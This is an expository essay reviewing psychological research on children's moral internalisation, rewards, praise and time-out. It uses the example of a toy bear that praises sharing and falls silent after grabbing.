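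Kochanska objected in *Beyond Cognition* (1994) that the model concentrates on how children process information and seems best suited to middle childhood and adolescence. She argued that internalisation in early childhood also depends on such things as emotional reactions to wrongdoing and the habit of checking an adult's reaction. *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* replied that the model gives emotion as much weight as thought and certainly applies to preschoolers. It also repeated that an account of discipline has to include the range of behaviour that parents find acceptable. Many parents would be happy with "He can have it when I've finished this lap," but a bear that recognises only sharing and grabbing has no category for that answer.

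The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which places motives on a continuum from external to integrated. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* applies the theory to a traditional Chinese primer of rules for children. A child with an external motive obeys to avoid punishment, a reprimand or the loss of a privilege. With an introjected motive, she obeys to avoid feeling ashamed, guilty or unworthy as a daughter. With an identified motive, she understands why the conduct matters. With an integrated motive, which is hard for a five-year-old to develop, the standard also fits with her other values.

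In the theory's terms, Ada's motive is external and Nina's is introjected, because Nina's conduct looks internalised but she is avoiding a bad feeling about herself. A bear that says "Good girl!" after each share could plausibly produce more children like Nina. Deci and Ryan would expect a child to adopt a demand more fully if it came with a reason, some choice and an acknowledgement of what she wants. The bear might say, "You like that truck. Sam has been waiting for it. Could he have it now, or after one more go?"

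Critics say this emphasis on autonomy reflects Western individualism and fits poorly with families who prize obedience. Deci and Ryan reply that autonomy in their sense means endorsing what one does, and that a child can wholeheartedly endorse obeying her grandmother. That answers the objection fairly well. A practical problem is that researchers usually identify these motives with questionnaires, which a five-year-old can't fill in, so they would have to infer Nina's motive from her behavior and a few remarks.

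### Aristotle on practice

Most of these accounts suggest that the bear is a poor teacher, but Aristotle's is more favourable. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. A child can't wait until she understands justice before practising it, because practice, guided by adults, is partly how she learns what it is. Adults also have to teach her to take pleasure and pain in the right things. As a claim about psychology, this predicts that a bear that gets a child to share often has at least begun to teach her to be just.

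A child who shares a thousand times for praise may only get better at sharing for praise. Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from doing it as a just person does, which requires knowing what one is doing, choosing the act for its own sake and acting from a settled character. A beginner meets none of these conditions but can still do a just act, in the same way that someone can write a grammatical sentence by copying a teacher.

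In his 1980 essay *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good*, the philosopher Myles Burnyeat suggested how practice could lead a child to value what she does. People can discover some pleasures only by trying the activity. A child who has never willingly given anyone a turn doesn't know what it is like when another child laughs and the game gets better. Once she finds out, she has a reason to share that didn't come from the toy. Something like this probably happened in the nursery-school experiment where a child kept up a new way of playing after the teachers stopped giving it attention.

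If Burnyeat is right, the timing of praise matters. Loud praise just as Sam takes the truck would draw her attention from his face to the bear. A bear that waited a few seconds and then asked her what Sam did next might work better, although delaying a reward usually weakens it. A company that wanted more sharing this week would choose immediate praise.

### The forbidden-toy experiments

All these theories imply that two children can behave the same way under pressure but learn different things from it. Social psychologists tested this directly in the 1960s. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) describes an experiment with 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, all about four years old. The children knew the experimenter well because he had spent several weeks playing with them.

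The experimenter showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a steam shovel, and ranked them by asking which toy in every possible pair the child would rather play with. He then put the second-favourite toy on a table and told the child not to play with it while he was out, although the others were allowed. In the mild condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child "just a baby." He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, then returned and had the child rank the toys again. Every child went through both conditions, on average 45 days apart, and half had the mild one first.

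No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it. The two threats prevented disobedience equally well, but the rankings differed between them.

| Condition | Ranked the toy higher | No change | Ranked it lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

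The last row comes from a later session with half of the children, in which the experimenter simply took the toy out of the room. The toy also became more attractive in that session, so the severe threat probably didn't cause the rise in the severe-threat row. IntroPsych's *Psychological Reactance* gives one possible explanation, that a ban restricts a person's freedom, which can make the forbidden object more alluring. Aronson and Carlsmith suggested more mundane explanations, such as boredom with the four other toys. The mild threat counteracted the rise, whatever its cause.

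They explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A child who wants the steam shovel but isn't playing with it feels this conflict unless she has a good reason to leave it alone. A severe threat is a good reason, but a mild one is weak, so she can reduce the conflict by deciding that the steam shovel isn't so good after all. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* presents another explanation, self-perception, in which people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. The child notices that she left the toy alone although hardly anything stopped her, and concludes that she doesn't much like it.

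Coming to like a steam shovel less is a change in taste rather than in moral values. Aronson and Carlsmith speculated that a mild threat against aggression might lead children to think less of aggression itself, but they didn't test this. In the bear's case, a child who holds back from grabbing might conclude that grabbing is wrong, or only that the truck is boring. It was also unclear whether the effect lasted. About 45 days later, 5 of the 11 children who had started with the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with 2 of the 11 who had started with the severe one. With so few children, that difference could easily be due to chance.

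In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman forbade children to play with a very desirable toy robot, under either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, the children who had resisted got a second chance to play with it, this time without a threat. Those who had resisted under the mild threat were less likely to play with the robot than those who had resisted under the severe one. This is evidence from the first two tests, since the children were acting without the original threat and weeks after the adult who made it had gone.

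In 1973, Mark Lepper had second-graders resist a forbidden toy under a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, he gave them a game in which they could win a prize by falsifying their scores. The children who had received the mild threat cheated less than those who had received the severe one. Disliking the toy can't explain honesty in a different game. Lepper proposed that the children in the mild-threat group had come to see themselves as the sort of child who keeps to rules. Of the forbidden-toy experiments, this one came closest to demonstrating a value, although nobody showed that the children's reasons had to do with other people.

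A later attempt to find such an effect failed. Domanic (1987) gave 60 children, whose average age was eight, two temptation tests a week apart. In the first, some had to watch a goldfish for 15 minutes and leave the television alone, either with no threat or with a strong one. In the second, an adult told each child not to turn round and look at some toys, then left for ten minutes. The severity of the first threat did not reliably affect which children turned round. Domanic called the findings inconclusive because of problems with the method. With only 60 children across five conditions, the study could have detected only a large effect.

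The dissonance explanation is also in doubt. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a 2024 replication with almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. The researchers told some clearly that they could refuse and simply instructed the others to write. The theory predicts that students with a free choice would change their minds more, since they had less outside pressure to blame. But both groups shifted by practically the same amount, about one point on a nine-point scale. They shifted more than students who had written about something neutral, so arguing against one's own view seems to change it for some reason. Critics of the replication found that students who felt freer changed more, but the replication team pointed out that nobody had planned this analysis in advance.

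The replication used students and essays, so it doesn't directly refute an experiment on four-year-olds and a steam shovel, but it weakens the case for the mechanism. *When Replication Fails*, the replication team's commentary, also says that dissonance studies often use samples too small to detect the effects they are looking for, and 22 preschoolers is a small sample. The finding that milder pressure has a more lasting effect is plausible and fits with Hoffman's account and self-determination theory, but it needs a large modern replication before a toy company relies on it.

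If the finding is right, the bear's silence should be only just strong enough to stop the child grabbing, because anything stronger gives her a complete explanation for her restraint. If it is too weak to stop her, she may justify the grab to herself, perhaps by deciding that Sam didn't really want the truck. The right strength would differ between children, as with the tortoise robot's hiding time, and a count of grabs would not show when the silence was stronger than necessary.

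### Telling the three apart

The same policy could therefore produce a child like Ada in one home and a child like Tess in another. Tess's parents might talk about Sam's feelings after each quarrel, and Sam might return the favour, while Ada learns mostly from the bear. Even within one home, a child may begin like Ada and become more like Tess as she gets older, with or without a bear.

Questionnaires for parents are the cheapest way to look for the difference. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* used one in which mothers rated how well their child behaved with no caregiver present, whether other people's wrongdoing bothered the child, and how readily the child confessed and made amends. Confessing and making amends are useful additions to the four tests, because a child who grabs Sam's truck undetected and then offers it back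 gets no reward from the bear. But a mother can't see what her child does when no adult is present, and one who bought the bear to improve her child's manners may rate the child too generously.

Direct measurements would be more convincing, preferably with a comparison group of children who have no such toy:

- **Leave the children alone.** Film the child and Sam, with the parents' consent, when the bear is out of the house and no adult is in the room. Compliance should drop sharply.
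- **Stop the praise and keep counting.** Leave the bear in place but have it respond in the same way to everything for several weeks. Compliance should fade as the child discovers the change, while a habit should last longer.
- **Change the situation.** Use a different child and something the bear never praised, such as a seat or a turn to speak. Ruth's habit would probably fail here.
- **Make sharing cost something.** Let the child give away stickers that she wants to keep, to a child who will never find out who gave them. This removes thanks and returned favours as well as the bear's praise.
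- **Ask for a reason in the new situation.** "He didn't have any" refers to the other child, and "I'd be bad" does not. This is the only item on the list that is likely to distinguish Nina from Tess.
- **Watch what follows a grab that nobody noticed.** See whether the child owns up or gives the toy back.

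## Rewards, praise and the wish to help

When the bear's praise stops, the child may go back to sharing as often as she did before the bear arrived, or she may share less. Psychologists call the second outcome overjustification, the loss of interest in an activity after an expected reward for it begins and then ends.

Extinction and satiation are more ordinary processes that can look much like overjustification. Suppose a child shared four times a day before she had the bear and nine times a day while it praised her. If the praise was the only reason for the extra five, extinction takes her back to about four when the praise stops. Satiation means that she has had enough of the reward or the activity. A child who has handed over trucks all afternoon may be sick of trucks by teatime but willing to share them again a few days later. Overjustification would take her below four, perhaps to two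 a day, and a rest would not bring her back up. To detect it, researchers need a similar group of children who never received the reward, because sharing can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a playmate becoming a nuisance.

### Drawing for a certificate

Early theories of reinforcement had trouble explaining play. People seem to play and explore without any outside reward, and psychologists came to call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity (*Beyond Reinforcement*, 2019). Extrinsic motivation depends on a separate reward. In 1971 Edward Deci paid students to solve puzzles they already enjoyed. Once the payments stopped, they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students he had never paid.

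In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett observed 51 nursery-school children aged three to five who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others drew and then received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest drew and received nothing. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out again during free play, with no certificates on offer. The children who had drawn for a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 18% for those who had received a surprise certificate and 17% for those who had received nothing.

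The surprise certificate makes this a good experiment. The children who received it had done the same activity and got the same object as the children who expected one, so they should have been just as tired of both. Yet they drew as much as the unrewarded children, which suggests that expecting the reward was what made children draw less. One explanation is self-perception, in which a child who draws to get a certificate concludes that she draws for certificates. Deci and Richard Ryan would say instead that the offer made her feel controlled, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

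Lepper and his colleagues also selected only the half or so of the nursery children who had shown most interest in drawing, as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes. A child who doesn't care for drawing has little interest to lose, and the same is presumably true of a five-year-old who hardly ever shares. A prize might get her to start sharing and do her no harm.

### Paying children to help

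Rewards increase helping while they are on offer. In *The Effect of Various Reward Situations on Children's Helping Behaviour*, Guttmann, Bar-Tal and Leiser offered 96 boys in kindergarten and second grade a tangible reward for helping, a social reward, an unspecified reward or no reward. The more concrete the reward, the more boys helped.

Dewar (2020), in a review of research for parents, describes a 1989 experiment in which Richard Fabes and colleagues asked children aged 6 to 12 to sort coloured paper for children in hospital. They promised some of the children a small toy for helping. All the children then had a chance to carry on sorting, but this time nobody mentioned a toy or the hospital. Those who had worked for a toy spent less time sorting and got less done. The drop was largest among children whose parents routinely gave such rewards at home, perhaps because they had already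 learned that adults reward help. But because nobody mentioned the hospital in the later session, it may partly have measured how much the children liked sorting paper.

The best-known experiment used much younger children. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello had an adult drop things such as pens and paper balls and reach for them without success. When children handed the object back, she gave 12 of them a cube that worked a jingling machine and said, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised another 12, and with the last 12 she just took the object and carried on. Every child had to help five times before moving on, so the results apply only to willing helpers.

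The adult then dropped things nine more times and gave nobody anything. To help her, a child usually had to leave a musical toy.

| What the child received earlier | Later trials in which the child helped |
| --- | --- |
| A cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The earlier treatment accounted for 26% of the variation in how much the children helped. That is a large effect, but the estimate is rough because each group had only 12 children. Only two children stopped helping altogether, and both had received cubes.

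Extinction alone doesn't explain why the cube group helped so much less than children who had never received anything, but disappointment might. A toddler who has just learned that helping earns a cube may be cross when no cube comes, and she may have cheered up by the next day. The experiment cannot rule this out because the later trials followed straight after the rewarded ones. The drawing experiment is stronger on this point because of its delay of at least a week. Warneken and Tomasello add that an effect at 20 months probably doesn't require much reasoning about oneself. They suggest that a child may come to see helping as a means to something better.

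Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the procedure with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is weak evidence either way, because hardly any children stopped in the original study, where the difference was in how often they helped.

### Gifts for sharing

*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) describes the experiment most similar to the case of the bear. A child and a hand puppet pulled a rope together to release four marbles. Three rolled to the child and one to the puppet. When the child gave up a marble to even things out, the puppet gave the child a small gift it had promised beforehand, thanked the child warmly, or did neither. After three rounds the rewards stopped.

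In the first study, with 48 children, those who had received gifts later shared fewer marbles than the others. The treatment accounted for 24% of the variation. The bear's designers want the effects of a reward to spread to new situations, but in this study the gifts seemed to reduce even sharing that nobody had rewarded. When an adult handed out dice unequally, no child in the gift group passed a die to the puppet. When only the child received stickers, 5 of the 16 children in the gift group kept all six, compared with one child who had been thanked and none of those who had received no response.

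The children might have been retaliating against a puppet that had announced there would be no more gifts. So the researchers ran a second study with another 48 children, in which an adult promised and gave the gifts and then left the room. The difference in marbles shrank, accounting for 11% of the variation, and a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in 13. The difference in dice remained. The groups no longer differed in the number of stickers they gave away, although the children who had received gifts needed more begging before they gave any. Over both studies, the gift group handed over a die once in 96 opportunities, compared with roughly three times in ten for the other children.

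A bear that rewards a child for sharing with Sam is more like the adult in the second study than the puppet in the first, because Sam, not the bear, wants the truck. The second study's weaker results are therefore the better guide to the bear's likely effect, though they still suggest that promised gifts do some harm.

Ulber and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds have an intrinsic motivation to be fair, but this may be too simple. *Beyond Good and Evil*, a review of helping and sharing in the first five years, proposes that children have several motives, including reputation and a wish to belong, which "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" don't capture well. A child who shared because she wanted the puppet to like her might have stopped once the exchange began to feel like a trade. She would then have lost a worthwhile motive for sharing, other than a love of fairness.

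### The dispute over reward

Researchers spent much of the 1990s arguing about how general the damage is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about a hundred experiments and concluded that rewards did not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found a drop only when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task, and teachers could easily avoid such rewards. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments that found much broader harm. It measured how long people chose to continue an activity after the reward ended.

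| Reward | Effect on later free-choice activity |
| --- | --- |
| Expected, for taking part | −0.40 |
| Expected, for finishing | −0.36 |
| Expected, for doing well | −0.28 |
| Unexpected | About 0 |
| Praise and positive feedback | +0.33 |

These effects are in standard deviations, so −0.40 means that the average rewarded person later does less of the activity than about two thirds of unrewarded people. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes that tangible rewards did more damage to children than to college students. The benefit of praise came mostly from the students. For children it was about 0.11, which could be due to chance.

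Much of the disagreement was over which experiments to average. Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and a reward can easily increase interest in a dull task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan kept dull tasks out of their main analysis. The two sides also classified some rewards differently. In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce analyzed the two kinds of task separately and also found that expected tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable activities when the rewards depended little on how well people performed. They still argued that rewards for meeting a definite standard are harmless or even helpful, while Deci and his colleagues found that rewards for doing well caused harm too.

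By 2001 the two sides agreed more than the titles of their papers suggested, though Cameron's included the phrase "The myth continues". Both thought that promising a child a prize just for doing something she already enjoys is a bad idea, and that praise is usually safe. The remaining dispute matters more for a tutoring program that rewards correct answers than for the bear, since it isn't clear what would count as a high score in sharing.

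Later work suggests the damage is less universal. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a synthesis which found that incentives and intrinsic motivation both predict performance, and that an incentive's effect depends on how directly it is tied to the behaviour. It also reports a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect of rewards on later motivation did not differ from zero. The drawing experiment therefore gives therapists no strong reason to stop using rewards with children who have these disabilities.

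Hardly any of this evidence concerns morals. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, nearly all the experiments in the large meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. Only a few small experiments, two of them from the same institute, have studied helping and sharing, but their results mostly point the same way.

### Objects, tokens and words

A company can design a toy to reward good behaviour with objects, tokens or words, and the choice affects what a child is likely to conclude.

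A reward that resembles the activity seems to do less damage to motivation. In *The Effects of Reward Proximity and Choice of Reward*, Marinak gave third-graders either a book or a token as a reward for reading. The tokens undermined their motivation to read, and letting children choose their reward made no apparent difference. By analogy, a game that the child and Sam play together would be a safer reward for sharing than a star on the bear's chest.

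Points and tokens may also make a good deed feel like a sale. Dewar describes experiments in which young children who had just handled coins were less helpful and generous than other children. This result needs caution because studies that use reminders of money to change adults' behaviour have often failed to replicate. Kohn (2015), a prominent opponent of rewards, cites more direct evidence from second- and third-graders. Children whom adults rewarded for giving to another child, or fined for not giving, were less likely than others to say they gave because they wanted to. This measure is similar to the fourth test of a value, the child's own reason.

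Praise is different because it usually isn't promised in advance and it tells the child something about what she did. In the experiments with toddlers and three-year-olds, it did no harm and no visible good, but most of those children were already helping or sharing so often that there was little room for improvement. Older children may be warier. Dewar warns that praise can backfire when they suspect an adult of using it to manipulate them.

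Adults can praise the act ("It was good that you gave some to those children") or the person ("You're someone who likes to help"). Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared the two in 1980 after children had donated some of their winnings from a game to poor children. Ulber and colleagues report that both kinds of praise increased later donations. When the children had a chance to be generous in other ways, praise for the person had more effect than praise for the act among eight-year-olds. The two worked about equally well among ten-year-olds, and neither had much effect among five-year-olds. A likely reason is that a five-year-old doesn't yet think of herself as having a stable character, so being told that she is generous has little influence on how she behaves later. Praise from a toy bear designed for five-year-olds may therefore do little to make them more generous in other situations.

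An adult's words can also appeal to a child's sense of who she is before she has done anything. Bryan, Master and Walton (2014), in *“Helping” Versus “Being a Helper”*, talked to 149 children aged three to six either about "helping" or about "being a helper", then gave them chances to help an adult while they were playing. The children who had heard the noun helped more. Those who had heard the verb helped no more than children who had heard nothing about helping, according to the Society for Research in Child Development (2014). "Be a helper" offers the child a description she may want to live up to, and because it isn't a reward, there is nothing to withdraw later. But the researchers measured helping only soon afterwards, and the children came from middle- to upper-middle-class homes, according to UC San Diego's *Want a Young Child to “Help” or “Be a Helper”?*.

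The same wording can backfire. Young (2018), in *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning*, describes later research in which four- and five-year-olds who had been encouraged to see themselves as "helpers" were more discouraged by everyday setbacks, such as spilling milk while trying to pour it. A child who thinks of herself as a helper may take the mess to mean that she isn't one, whereas a child who was just helping may see it as one attempt that went badly.

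Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck had found something similar in 1999 with kindergarteners who acted out scenes in which a teacher praised them. Those who heard praise like "You're a good girl" gave up more readily after a later mistake than those praised for their effort or strategy. Nina, who shares because "bad girls don't share", would be especially vulnerable to this, because if the bear praises her for being good when she shares, one grab becomes evidence that she is bad.

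### Points for conduct at school

Many children already earn points for behaviour through software. In ClassDojo, a widely used classroom app, a teacher taps a child's cartoon monster to award a point for behaviour such as helping others or staying on task, and can take points away for misbehaviour. The teacher chooses the categories and watches for the behaviour, which avoids the bear's trouble with silent thefts. Parents can follow the points on their phones. Some teachers let children exchange points for prizes, which makes the points tokens in the strict sense.

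In several small studies, teachers used ClassDojo to run behaviour games, and disruption generally fell while the games were in use. The studies mostly measured calling out, leaving seats and similar behaviour over a few weeks. They don't show whether a child who earned points for helping keeps helping after the teacher stops giving points.

The best long-term evidence comes from the Good Behavior Game, which doesn't use an app. Teams of pupils win rewards if they break few rules. Researchers assigned the game to some first-grade classrooms in Baltimore in the 1980s and followed the children into adulthood. Boys who had been very aggressive at six had fewer drug problems and less antisocial behaviour as young adults if their class had played it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards for conduct always do harm. But these boys had little willingness to behave that a reward could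 undermine, and the game gave their classmates a reason to help them behave. Unlike an app that awards a point for every good deed all year, the teachers also moved from immediate prizes to later, less tangible ones and began to play the game without announcing it.

### Praise from a robot

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested praise from a physics tutoring system in ordinary classrooms for about four months. Children aged 6 to 10 used the system alone whenever they liked, working with a balance scale and later a pair of ramps. It praised effort with lines such as "I see you tried your best!" When a child found a task easy and then picked a harder one, it said, "Great, you are choosing a challenge, I like that!" When a child picked an easier task, it said she could learn more from a difficult one.

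Twenty children heard the praise through headphones while a small humanoid robot called Zeno looked at them and smiled. Another 24 heard the same words in the same voice, also through headphones, but with no robot. Before and after, the researchers measured growth mindset, the belief that people can become more capable through effort, by asking the children how far they agreed with statements about it.

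| Group | Growth score before (out of 4) | Growth score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise from the robot (20 children) | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Praise through headphones only (24 children) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| No robot and no praise (17 children) | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The rise was statistically significant only with the robot, but a direct comparison of the two rises found no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell what caused the improvement. The robot and headphone groups were also at different sites of one Montessori school, and the third group was at another school, so the difference could have come from a teacher or a class. Scores for a fixed mindset, the belief that ability can't change much, did not differ between the robot and headphone groups.

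The questionnaire is also a weakness, because a child who has often heard "We can learn from a mistake!" may agree with a similar statement afterwards because she remembers the right answer. The researchers did not report whether the children kept trying at hard problems once the machine was gone.

None of this is about morals, since believing that effort makes you cleverer isn't a standard of conduct towards other people, and nobody in the study had to give anything up. The study is relevant to the bear because it shows that children will keep using a machine that praises them, over months and without an adult beside them, and that they may come to repeat its views. Most of the children could probably have had only about ten sessions of about ten minutes each, and a bear at home might talk to a child for longer than that in a weekend.

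### Three ways to write the bear's praise

When the child shares, the bear says something warm and then suggests a game. The child soon learns to expect the game, so it works partly like a promised reward.

The bear's makers could have it say, "Share your truck and you'll earn a star. Five stars unlock a new song!" This would probably raise sharing fastest, and it might suit a child who almost never shares. It is the riskiest version for a child who already shares willingly. Once the songs run out, she may share less than she did before she had the bear, perhaps even with things it never rewarded her for sharing, like crayons or a place on the bench. A maker who still wanted to use stars could reduce the risk by awarding them unannounced, then less and less often.

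Or the bear could praise the child herself: "You're such a good sharer!" At five, this will probably have little effect on how she behaves elsewhere, though it may work better when she is a few years older. But if she later grabs instead of sharing, and the bear that called her a good sharer that morning is silent, she may conclude that she has stopped being one. Saying "You can be a sharer" before Sam arrives might get her to share that afternoon, but it carries the same risk if the turn-taking ends in a fight.

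The third version would describe the act and its effect: "You gave Sam a turn. What's he doing with the truck?" It promises nothing, so she has no reward to miss when the bear is switched off. It also directs her attention to Sam, as Martin Hoffman recommends in his account of induction. It will probably increase sharing more slowly than stars would, and the experiments provide clearer evidence that this kind of praise is harmless than that it helps. The bear should also leave her free to say no. In an experiment that Dewar describes, 72 children aged three to five either had to give a sticker to a sad puppet or could choose whether to. Those who had to give one were later only half as likely to give away most of their stickers as those who could choose.

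A toy bear that can't see Sam has to ask the child how he is instead of telling her that he is happy. If she answers that he's crying because she gave him the broken truck, the bear should not congratulate her.

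## Withheld attention: time-out, conditional affection and exclusion

When a child grabs, the bear falls silent for two minutes. Parents sometimes do much the same, as when a father stops answering his daughter for two minutes after she snatches another child's spade. An onlooker could not tell whether he is waiting for her whining to stop, carrying out a penalty she knows about, showing her that he likes her less when she misbehaves, or shutting her out. Psychologists distinguish these four responses, and the evidence of harm is stronger for some than for others.

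### Four reasons not to answer a child

In planned ignoring, an adult gives no attention to a particular behaviour, usually one that attention has kept going, such as whining. The child stays where she is, and the adult responds again once the behaviour stops.

Time-out is short for "time-out from positive reinforcement". For a few minutes, the adult moves the child away from whatever she was enjoying because of something she did. Xu, Tully and Dadds (2024), in *Generation time-out grows up*, trace the practice to the 1960s, when it offered parents an alternative to physically and emotionally abusive punishment. It depends on a "time-in" with plenty of warmth and attention, since otherwise the child has nothing to miss.

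Conditional regard means giving a child more affection when she meets expectations and less when she does not. Martin Hoffman called the second practice love withdrawal.

Mermier (2023) defines ostracism as being ignored and excluded. Rejection is more explicit, because somebody tells the person that she is not wanted.

| | What the other person turns away from | Does the child know the rule? | Does she know when it will end? | Is affection at stake? |
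| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned ignoring | One behaviour | Often | Yes, when she stops | No |
| Time-out | One act | Yes | Yes, after a few minutes | Not if the adult does it properly |
| Conditional regard | The child, when she falls short | She has to infer it | No | Yes |
| Ostracism | The child | Usually not | No | Yes, or at least her place in the group |

The bear's silence doesn't fit neatly into any row. The designers wrote something like a time-out, with a single cause and a fixed end. It isn't planned ignoring, because it starts after the grab is over. But a child who doesn't know what caused the silence or when it will end may experience it as ostracism, and a child who loves the bear may think it has stopped loving her.

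### Time-out and its critics

Time-out and ignoring make young children more compliant in the short term. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* pooled 19 randomized experiments that tested one technique at a time, mostly with children aged three to eight. Its estimates are in standard deviations.

| Parent's response | Experiments | Effect on compliance | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
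| Time-out | 7 | 1.57 | 0.84 to 2.29 |
| Ignoring | 4 | 0.88 | 0.04 to 1.72 |
| Telling the child what she did wrong | 3 | 0.72 | 0.26 to 1.19 |
| Praise for complying | 7 | 0.20 | −1.18 to 1.59 |

An effect of 1.57 means that the average child in the time-out groups was more compliant than about 94% of the comparison children. The estimate for ignoring is less certain, because observers saw a small effect (0.36) while parents reported a very large one (1.77). The estimate for praise is too imprecise to rule out much. Still, the bear's silence may well change a child's immediate behavior more than its praise does. Most of the experiments lasted one session, and none followed the children for more than several weeks.

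*What to Teach Parents to Reduce Disruptive Child Behavior* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) analysed 154 trials of parent training programmes to see which of 26 techniques the more successful ones taught. Programmes that taught praise did better, as did those that taught natural or logical consequences. Teaching time-out was associated with better results only where children already had behaviour problems or early signs of them. No technique was associated with longer-lasting effects. The programmes differed in other ways too, so the comparisons can't prove that any one technique was responsible, but they suggest that a five-year-old without such problems may not need time-outs. If a child grabs a truck from Sam, a logical consequence is that Sam gets it back, but an adult has to arrange that because a toy bear can't.

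In 2014 Daniel Siegel and Tina Bryson argued in *Time* magazine that time-outs hurt children. Critics say that children experience isolation as rejection, which can hurt as much as physical pain and damages their attachment to their parents. Siegel and Bryson later wrote that they were objecting to the misuse of time-outs. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED quotes them as accepting "brief, infrequent, previously explained breaks from an interaction" followed by positive contact with a parent.

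The most reassuring evidence comes from *Longitudinal Relationship Between Time-Out and Child Emotional and Behavioral Functioning* (Knight and colleagues, 2020), which followed American children from early childhood to fifth grade. It found no significant differences in the children's emotions, behaviour or relationships with their parents between families that used time-out and families that didn't. According to Newswise, 28% of the nearly 1,400 parents in the sample said they used time-out when their child was three. Asking parents at one age is a crude measure and could miss a small harm. Xu and colleagues mention one study that found a correlation of 0.13 between time-out and anxiety, but that study did not define time-out.

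Defenders of time-out often say it is safe when parents do it properly. Roach, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Time-out under scrutiny*, surveyed 474 Australian caregivers of children aged six to eight. Time-out that followed the guidelines was associated with better mental health and more secure attachment, while inconsistent or punitive time-out was associated with worse outcomes on both. But each caregiver answered every question on one occasion, and a calm time-out is easier with a calm, secure child, as the researchers acknowledge. They also say that experts don't count an angry or misdirected attempt as time-out, which makes the claim that time-out is safe partly true by definition. Knight's study avoids this problem by counting whatever parents called time-out.

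Children with a history of abuse or other adversity are the hardest case for time-out. Roach, Lechowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Using Time-out for Child Conduct Problems in the Context of Trauma*, followed 205 families through a parenting programme that included time-out. Children with high exposure to adversity improved at least as much as the others, but the programme also taught other skills, so the improvement can't be credited to time-out alone. In the University of Sydney's *Is time out damaging your child* (2019), Mark Dadds says that time-out was never meant to withdraw love. He also co-authored this trial, the Australian survey and Xu's paper, so a good deal of the recent defence of time-out comes from one research group.

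A child may take a time-out as a loss of love, even if the designers didn't mean it that way. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* suggests that time-out and ignoring may work because they briefly cut the child off from her parent, which makes her want to reconnect. If so, time-out differs from love withdrawal mostly in what happens before and after it.

Time-outs are fairly demanding to do well. Indiana University School of Medicine's *The Time Out Controversy* lists a spoken warning and reason, a safe place away from toys and siblings, and a duration of about three minutes for children aged three to seven. Parents often don't meet these standards. Xu and colleagues asked 407 Australian students about their childhoods, and 334 remembered time-outs. Only 23% of these said that their parents had been calm, 31% that the time-out came straight after the misbehaviour, and 51% that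 parent and child made up afterwards. Students who remembered better-run time-outs reported somewhat better mental health, though memory may have biased both answers.

The bear would be calmer and quicker to respond than most parents, since it never loses its temper and can go quiet within seconds. But it gives no warning or reason, doesn't make up with the child afterwards, and leaves her among her other toys. Woodfield, Brodd and Hetrick (2021), in *Time-Out with Young Children*, also say that time-out should be infrequent, whereas a child who grabs ten times in an afternoon would spend twenty minutes with a silent bear.

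### Affection that depends on behaviour

Hoffman thought that love withdrawal could be harder on a young child than force, because the child may not know, as the parent does, that the coldness will end. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein compared parents' discipline with seventh-graders' guilt, consideration for others and other signs of moral development. In middle-class families, children tended to have more mature scores if their mothers explained how an act affected other people, and less mature scores if their mothers relied on force and threats. Love withdrawal had little consistent relation to the scores.

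In 1982 Gene Brody and David Shaffer counted the associations that researchers had found between each kind of discipline and children's moral maturity. They counted 38 positive and 6 negative associations for induction, 7 positive and 32 negative for power assertion, and 8 positive and 11 negative for love withdrawal. The love withdrawal result is about what one would expect if it made no difference. A count like this ignores the size and quality of the studies, but it suggests that the distress a parent causes by withdrawing affection does little for a child's moral development.

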